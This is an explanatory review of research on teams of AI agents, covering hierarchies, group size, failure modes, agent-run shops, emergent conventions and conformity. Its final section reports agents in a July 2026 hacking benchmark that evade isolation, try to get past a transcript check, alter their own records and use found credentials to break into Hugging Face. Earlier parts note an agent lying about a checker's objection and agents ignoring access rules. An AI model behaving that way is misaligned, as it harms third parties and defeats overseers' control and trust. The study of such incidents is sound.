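- Agents choose roles simultaneously, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks to guide them.

Another AI model graded the work on a scale from 0.25 to 1. With eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, taking turns scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, announcing roles 0.510 and choosing simultaneously 0.503. Dochkina repeated the two best methods with 16 agents on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Taking turns scored 12–14% higher than the coordinator with each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the scores were 0.875 and 0.767.

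The paper's title overstates the benefit of freedom. The agents with the most freedom did worst, and the best method had them work in a fixed order. Agents who took turns could also read finished work, which the coordinator's workers could not, and this extra information could account for the whole advantage. Testing a coordinator whose workers also took turns would have separated the effect of this information from the effect of choosing roles. The benefit of choosing roles also depended on the model. In a separate test with eight agents, letting them choose raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered the score of GLM-5, an open-weight model, from 0.574 to 0.519.

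Agachan and colleagues ran the cleanest of the three experiments because they changed only the manager's authority. Five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops from specifications and customer reviews. They produced two reports on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. For one report the manager could order up to two revisions, and for the other it could only comment.

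Five models graded the reports. The flat team averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness and the hierarchy 4.62. The flat team's writing was also slightly clearer. The hierarchy used 51.5% more tokens. Agachan and colleagues traced the difference to the revisions. First drafts from the hierarchy had about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the flat team's reports. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added qualifications. The hierarchy's final reports contained 53% more hedges per thousand words.

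Nearly every report had all the laptop's specifications right, so the manager had almost no such errors to catch. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to send work back helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The extra cost is better established than the harm. A tenth of a point is a small gap, and two human raters preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices that weren't ties, barely more than half. Some of the added hedges may also have been justified, and a count of hedges doesn't show which ones were.

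| Study | What the manager did | Flat alternative | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Planned the work and limited who took part | Open discussion among seven agents | Hierarchy, in seven of nine comparisons |
| Dochkina | Assigned roles in advance | Agents choosing roles simultaneously | Hierarchy |
| Dochkina | Assigned roles in advance | Agents taking turns in a fixed order | Flat team |
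| Agachan and colleagues | Ordered revisions | Fixed order, with a manager that could only comment | Flat team, narrowly |

The results mostly agree when compared this way. Both winning flat teams worked in a fixed order, with each agent building on finished work, while the losing flat teams had no such order. An order of work seems to help with or without a manager. Once a team has one, a manager who contributes only opinions seems to add mainly overhead.

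Agachan and colleagues explain this differently. They argue that hierarchies do better than flat teams on tasks with short, checkable answers and worse on open-ended ones. MuSR doesn't fit this well, because its answers are short and the flat team still won with two of the three models. Researchers can grade those answers easily with an answer key, but a reviewing agent has no key and must work through the murder mystery again.

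### What more agents add

In a trial published in August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own computer, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, which could not communicate and were each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

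The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

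Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this way of working to prove better in the future. The trial can't yet show that, because the group could both talk on a forum and search wherever it liked, while the other agents could do neither. Testing a third set of agents that could search anywhere but not talk would show how much the forum helped.

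Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Here the agents depended on one another's code, which made coordination much harder. Some groups' prompts told them only to form teams, some listed the teams to form, and some set up a chief executive whose assignments the other agents had to take. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. This is weak evidence against chief executives, because a test that every group fails can't show much about what would help a group succeed.

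The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few accepted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the newest model in the trial, often worked on other agents' files and still got most of their changes accepted.

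A simpler experiment shows how a group can become too big. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, show each agent a small piece of a country's flag, and the agents have to work out the country together. In the basic version, one agent at a time gives another its guess, sometimes with a reason, and each agent remembers at most eight messages. NTT Research, a laboratory owned by the Japanese technology company NTT, ran this with groups of 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy peaked at 16, levelled off at 32 and then fell, according to the laboratory's own summary, Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*

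In one example, the hidden flag was France's, which has vertical stripes of blue, white and red. Peru's are red, white and red, so a piece showing only white and red fits both flags. A group of four agents had too little evidence between them, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Pavlova and Tanaka call a result a split when no answer has 85% support and at least two have 25% each. Larger groups split more often but agreed on a wrong answer less often. A split may be better than a wrong consensus for anyone relying on the group, because they can see that the agents disagree.

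Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports Pavlova's explanation that members of a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the experimenters draw the pairs at random. The limit on memory seems a more likely cause, because eight messages can cover more than half of an agent's peers in a group of 16 but only about an eighth of them in a group of 64. If so, the peak at 16 reflects this way of talking more than it reflects groups in general. Shaw also warns that the number is specific to the task, model and design.

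Other tests put the best size elsewhere. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated as equals peaked earlier. Kim and colleagues gave every group the same total budget and found that the number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents, n:

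turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so each agent in a larger group has far less of the budget for reasoning. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. That result measures efficiency, not the quality of the applications, and total token use kept rising with group size.

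Dochkina found no significant change in quality between 64 agents, which scored 0.964, and 256, which scored 0.967. These were the easiest tasks in the experiment, and the scores were so close to the maximum that a larger group had almost no room to improve. About 45% of the 256 agents chose not to take part.

Agents that never communicate avoid most of these problems. Pavlova and Tanaka cite earlier work in which agents answered separately and then voted, and the results kept improving as the number of agents rose. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 11 about 75%. Copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would help them less.

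Experiments also disagree about whether the manager or the workers should have the better model. In a version of the flag game with eight agents and a manager who saw only their reports, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in web research, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The results probably differ because the hard part of the flag game falls to the manager, who has to reconcile conflicting reports, while the hard part of web research falls to the workers, who have to find the facts. In Cursor's SQLite project, a strong planner did the design, and cheap workers were good enough.

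### How groups of agents fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues produced the best-known classification of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They read the records of agent teams at work and noted what went wrong. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven systems, and they sort the failures into 14 kinds in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each category, from an analysis of over 200 records:

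- Faults in the design or the instructions account for 42%. Agents ignore what the task says, for example, or repeat steps they have finished.
- Agents working at cross purposes account for 37%. They carry on without asking about an unclear request, or disregard what another agent told them.
- Poor checking accounts for 21%. Agents stop too early, or approve a wrong result.

The examples come from the list of failures in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

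Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to fix these failures, because even very capable agents can fail in a badly designed organisation. The game trial is partly evidence against this, since newer models with the same prompts largely stopped losing work to conflicts. Many of the listed failures, such as ignoring instructions or stopping early, could also happen to an agent working alone, so the shares don't measure how much organising agents worsens their performance.

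Kim and colleagues ran lone agents and teams on the same tasks. Teams with an orchestrator left out an earlier fact in 8.3% of cases, against 16–25% for the baseline. But teams also had failures that a lone agent can't have, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% when agents debated as equals, and 12.4% when a team had an orchestrator and its workers also talked directly to each other.

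The error growth they report, 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, is an estimate of the extra work that failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% for one agent to 63% for independent agents and 54% with an orchestrator. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

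Different structures also seem to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents made forecasts. Agents that criticised one another persuaded a correct minority to change its view. Agents in a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident forecast, because no later stage checked it. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. With only one case of each failure, the paper illustrates the risks but doesn't show how common they are.

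Two classifications from October 2026 extend the list. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behaviour precedes a right answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These agents have no shared history to lose, but they may never discover that another agent has the ability they need.

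### Businesses run by agents

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a single agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got newer models, better tools and two other agents to work with. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, while Clothius designed and sold custom merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London.

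The chief executive agent probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business revenue too. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a future onion delivery, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

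Anthropic explains that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. It credits some of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also thinks Clothius helped, because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs. This account fits the finding by Agachan and colleagues, since the procedure checked Claudius's quotes against facts, while Cash, the chief executive, mostly offered another opinion. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over the same months and had no second shop for comparison, so its account of what worked is a judgement.

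Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. A café in Sweden passed a labour inspection. Lichtenberg gives no profit figures, and most of the account comes from Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs. Petersson says the agents do better in simpler businesses.

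Andon Labs also had an agent called Vendo take orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before. Petersson said it does well with one task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. Separate orders are easy to divide among agents, so a team might have helped, though Andon Labs didn't report trying one.

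### Which tasks reward structure

Kim and colleagues have the broadest evidence on when a team beats one agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with a lone agent and four kinds of team. Agents in a team worked independently, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or reported to an orchestrator while also talking directly to each other. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a lone agent, but results varied enormously. The table gives the best and worst team results as a change from the lone agent's success rate.

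| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Whether the task divides into separate parts seems to matter most. To analyse a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. In the video game Minecraft, each step of making an object depends on the one before. When asked to make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, though only the crafting needed to be a separate job. Kim and colleagues gave the financial and Minecraft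 tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast.

The fixed token budget made the penalty for using a team larger. A team got no more tokens in total than a lone agent, so every message left fewer for thinking. This is a fair way to compare value for money, but a company willing to pay for more tokens, as Anthropic was in its search for flaws, would probably lose less by using a team.

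Another predictor is how well one agent does alone. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when P is above 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. On the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, this rule gave the right answer for 94% of the combinations of model and task.

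The 45% is only a rough guide. The 0.040 in the equation could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would put the turning point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. After accounting for having only six kinds of task, Kim and colleagues treat the pattern as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect. The table has exceptions on both sides of 45%. A team of equals improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate in office work, and an orchestrator made command-line work worse even though a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

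Whether a team helps also depends on how easily agents can check the work. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a lone agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the results are numbers. The number of tools is a less reliable guide to whether a team will help. Kim and colleagues found that a team's overhead tends to hurt performance on tasks with many tools, but office work had the most tools, 16, and still gained from a team of equals.

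The full equation picked the best arrangement 87% of the time for tasks like those it was fitted to, compared with 20% for a random choice. It predicts success rates much less accurately for kinds of task it wasn't fitted to, so a company with an unusual job would still have to run its own comparison.

Better models raise the lone agent's score, which leaves a team less to add, but they also lose less work when they share it, as Sonnet 5 did in the game trial. The strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The turning point has probably moved since then, but we can't tell from their data in which direction.

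## How groups of agents acquire shared norms and memory

A firm's culture usually means the habits and loyalties its staff share, but agents can share habits without loyalty. They may act alike because someone wrote rules into their prompts, because they read records that earlier agents left, or because they follow conventions, which are ways of acting that members adopt because the others do.

Rules, records and conventions can all outlast any single agent. The next agent gets the same prompt and can open the same files. A convention can survive without being written down, because newcomers usually adopt what the group already does, but only if the group changes gradually. If an operator replaced every agent at once, the rules and records would survive, but any unwritten convention would be lost.

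Written rules are the easiest to set up, but agents don't always obey them. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes an early system for writing CVs and cover letters in which prompts told each agent which documents it could use. Agents often used other documents they could see, however strongly Waites worded the prompts. They followed the rule only after Waites removed their access to those documents in software.

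An agent's memory can shape its behaviour about as much as the persona its designers give it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a social network of 50 agents, all on one model. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. Giving an agent another agent's memory moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than giving it the donor's persona did.

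A written record still leaves out some of what its writer knew. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in artificial worlds where the researchers knew what each agent ought to pass on, and every model lost knowledge at the hand-off. A chain of eight agents, each briefed by the one before, made about as much progress as a single agent did in four lives. Records can also preserve mistakes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that inherit a whole memory also inherit any false entries planted in it, and may reinforce them through use.

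### The naming game

Conventions are harder to observe than files, so researchers study them with the naming game, in which a group has to agree on a name without a leader. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli, reports an experiment with human players. In the model behind the experiment, players first invent many words, which then spread and compete until one takes over.

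Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used language models as the players. Their game runs like this:

1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order and a record of its last five rounds. It chooses a letter without knowing its partner's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
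4. Each agent learns what its partner chose and adds the round to its record, which drops the oldest round once it is full.
5. The program picks another pair.

The prompt did not mention a group, and agents earned no points for agreement beyond their pair. At the start, two agents matched about one time in ten. By about round 15, groups on three of the four models had settled on a single letter, while groups on Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

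A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows why. An agent on Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. If one letter is slightly more common, agents using it match more often, so they tend to keep it while agents using the other letter switch, until the other letter disappears.

A bias toward M, and not just chance, helped decide which letter won. Agents with empty records had no measurable preference between Q and M, but a preference appeared by their third choice. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small early advantage, which grew as more agents used it.

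Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn the letter a group had settled on by adding agents that always played the other one. The share of added agents needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. Experiments with people suggest a share of about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents' behaviour may not be spontaneous, because they might be reproducing research from their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many predicted that everyone would end up agreeing.

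Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models assumed they had a single opponent. In a large group, sticking with the first letter that works would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. A memorised script also wouldn't explain how a minority can overturn a letter everyone already uses. The reply is convincing about how a whole group comes to agree, and about which letter wins, since no published study could have taught a model to favour M over Q. It doesn't show that the models try to match spontaneously, but the points in the prompt explain well enough why they try.

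### How group size changes the result

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) then varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Their agents chose between two words from one of eleven pairs with some social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups without running the models. The largest group had a million agents, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

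Interaction often strengthened a preference the agents already had, but it could also create or reverse one. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The direction of the change also depended on the model. Groups on two models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his", even though their starting preferences were nearly identical.

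The result was more predictable in larger groups. Groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in every run. A few chance matches early on can decide the word in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how the model responds to its record decides the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama groups often failed to settle on either word for two pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

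A developer who tests ten agents and then deploys a thousand could therefore get a result that was hard to foresee from the test. It is unclear how far this applies to real work, because every group ran on a single model, any agent could interact with any other, and the task was only to match words. Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but they explicitly distinguish this from going against human values.

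### Conformity and tipping points

Agents in the naming game earn points for choosing the same name. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that models also follow a majority when they gain nothing by it. In the main experiments, 50 agents each held one of two opinions. At every step, a program picked one agent, showed it the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous opinion. The study tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

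They measured the balance of opinion as m, which is 1 if everyone supports opinion A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The chance that an agent picks A closely followed

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here β is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own bias towards A. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, the agent picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but 4% when all of them support B.

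Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. A group settles where its members' choices reproduce the existing balance, which means that m = tanh(β(m + h)). With the values above, a group can settle with about 94% of its members supporting B, even though every one of them leans towards A. This can happen only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

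|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For a β of 2, the limit on h is about 0.27.

One pair set "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards self-identification when they started from an even split. When 70% of the agents started with biological classification, runs went either way, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups on the same model returned to renewables from any starting point. More than 60% of Gemma's pairs fell within the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

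Outsiders can push a group into such a state by adding stubborn agents that never change their opinion. If z is the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, the group tips when z passes

z_c = β × (1 − tanh²[β(m_c + h)]) − 1,

where m_c is the balance, counting the stubborn agents, at which the old majority stops being stable. In the example above, z_c comes to about 0.40, so 20 stubborn agents could turn a group of 50 from A to B. The group would stay with B after they left. In the experiment on gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted 50 ordinary ones for good, while on renewable energy even 225 had only a temporary effect. For some pairs the threshold was below 10%.

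This can be consistent with the finding that large groups always end up with the same word, because the two experiments start differently. Agents in the naming game begin with empty records, whereas De Marzo and colleagues could start a group with a majority already in place. Flint and colleagues' theory of very large groups allows for both results, because for some pairs of words, either word would be stable once every agent used it.

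De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. The term is strong, because such a reversal is harmless when the choice is between cats and dogs, and many of the political pairs have no agreed right answer. The agents also saw opinions without arguments and had little or no chance to reason before replying. Agents might be less likely to abandon a safety rule that they have strong reasons to follow. But De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, so better models may not solve the problem.

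### When agents act alike without a convention

Agents can also act alike without influencing each other. The 18 of 30 agents that named their branch "mvp-game-loop" had all started at the same time, on the same model. Anthropic saw the same thing in a writing workshop, where several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When a swarm had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They ran into similar failures, although they could have shared what they learned.

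The branch name came from what the agents had in common before they met, so it doesn't count as a convention. The difference matters when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A convention of taking turns would have helped. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on one, though it expects the result to depend on their prompts and on how cooperative the model is.

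Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents pool their facts, and found that discussion doesn't guarantee that they use what they know. It ran 400 discussions per model, each ending in a vote. Anthropic compares the result to human groups, whose members often don't mention facts that only they know, or drop them once a consensus forms.

Telling agents to listen more to a lone dissenter would make them easier to fool. In a companion test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but it had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

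Mythos 5 was also the best model at pooling hidden facts, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that more advanced models conform more. The tests may measure different things, because Anthropic's agents had facts to argue about, while the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study had only a list of the other agents' opinions.

### A memory that people look after

Anthropic observes that human societies handle this problem through institutions such as courts and peer review, rather than by making everyone more trusting or more suspicious. Waites built something similar for writing documents, a system of seven agents called the Perseverance Composition Engine. The Composer writes a draft, the Corroborator checks it against the sources, and the Critic, which cannot open the sources, judges whether the draft is clear and complete. A reviewer who knows the evidence exists may not notice that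 the text fails to present it.

Every document has one of six visibility levels, which determine who can open it. Some are open to every agent, some only to the Critic, and archived ones stay on file but out of normal use. Waites's Critic only has to judge the text as an outside reader would, whereas the members of Anthropic's groups have to pool facts with each other.

The system separates short-term from long-term memory. Within a project, the Composer remembers earlier drafts and the feedback on them. It loses that memory when the project ends, which Waites intends to prevent old habits from becoming fixed. Long-term memory consists of stored documents, which an agent called the Curator maintains. A person decides which finished work to keep and tells the Curator to add keywords and summaries, so that later agents can judge whether a document is relevant without reading all of it. Waites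 concludes that institutional memory builds up only if someone keeps choosing what goes into it.

Memory within a project also helped to catch a lie. When asked to correct a claim about how the system worked, the Composer falsely claimed that the checking agent had raised an objection earlier. The checking agent looked through its history and found no such objection. After two more evasions, the Composer admitted that the instruction seemed to contradict the code and asked which was right.

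According to Waites, the Corroborator judged 52% of the drafts it reviewed across 474 tasks to be fabricated. Completed projects took 4.3 rounds on average and cost $0.29. These figures don't show that dividing information improved the drafts, because Waites had no system without that division for comparison. Some "fabricated" verdicts may also be wrong. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory, but in an epilogue to an earlier version of the paper, Waites insists that the evidence was there in the system's behaviour. The system wrote nearly all of the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

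### Whether "culture" explains anything more

One way to test whether culture adds anything is to give several groups the same model and files and see whether they still turn out differently. Small groups do turn out differently in the naming game. When three GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", they settle on "White" in about 40% of runs and "African" in the rest, and only chance in the pairings and the agents' choices separates one run from another. Groups of 1,000 agents all settle on the same word, which can be predicted from the model alone.

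The opinion experiments give stronger evidence, because those agents remember nothing. Each agent bases its answer on what the others think at that moment. Yet two groups with the same model and prompt can hold opposite opinions for a long time if stubborn agents once pushed them in different directions. Training and stored files cannot explain that difference, because they are the same for both groups.

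In a richer setting, history seems to matter less. Alisch and colleagues ran their 50-agent network ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measures of group behaviour stayed stable across the runs, so most of what an observer might call the group's culture came from the setup. Some of the same pairs of agents also became regular contacts again more often than chance would predict, though this held up fully only with the main combination of model and personas.

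Culture can also mean a shared sense of what members ought to do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) looked for this in a game where each agent in a group of four chose how much of a ten-point allowance to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it gave. After every round, they privately asked each agent what was typical to give and what was acceptable. The agents came to agree on both, though more closely on what was typical. In data pooled across the models, agents that gave less than they had called acceptable tended to give more in the next round.

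This looks more like a norm than agreement on a letter does, but asking the questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 points with all four models. The agents' answers went into their prompts for later rounds, so an agent that gave more because it had called a higher amount acceptable was also reading its own earlier answer.

Culture, in the narrower sense of a group's history, still matters when an operator has to correct the group. If the agents have settled on a bad convention, there may be no faulty file to fix. Under the conformity model, replacing the agents one at a time wouldn't help, because each newcomer would copy the rest. The operator would have to restart them all together or change what they can see of each other's choices.

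## The agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them no common goal, manager or rules for working together. Within a day one agent was coordinating many of the others, and within five days they had customs for reserving a shared file, blocking a plan and proving who had written a message. These customs determined which agents could do what, unlike the conventions in the laboratory experiments, which only settled the choice of a letter or opinion.

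Two accounts came out on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the organisation in the most detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13, using AI for much of the reading. The other account, OpenAI's technical report, covers a longer period, from the spring to July 20.

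### From a request for help to an intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own test environment without direct internet access, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It left out the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

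Agents had improvised message boards before. On May 12, in a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a software store shared by many agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. On July 4 heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline, and OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board. OpenAI admits that an internal team had seen some of this activity in May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board meant. Testing resumed on July 7.

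By the late afternoon of July 8 (all times are UTC), some agents were communicating again. That evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the message board that became popular. It had concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise it had started this, since it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

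According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, but they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag, since the evidence would stay in its transcript. The agents spent the following days trying to get past the transcript check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

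The agents tried to make their tasks easier, to learn how the scorer worked and to alter the records of their own actions. On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by 16:00 most messages on the board concerned Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

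OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20, about a week after the intrusion ended, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board as PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld the part of the name in brackets). It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder reasoned that the new agent could "take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked it and skipped an inspection that the founder had already done. Weber's offices also outlast the people who hold them, but no rule had created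 this one. Nobody has measured how much information was lost in the hand-off.

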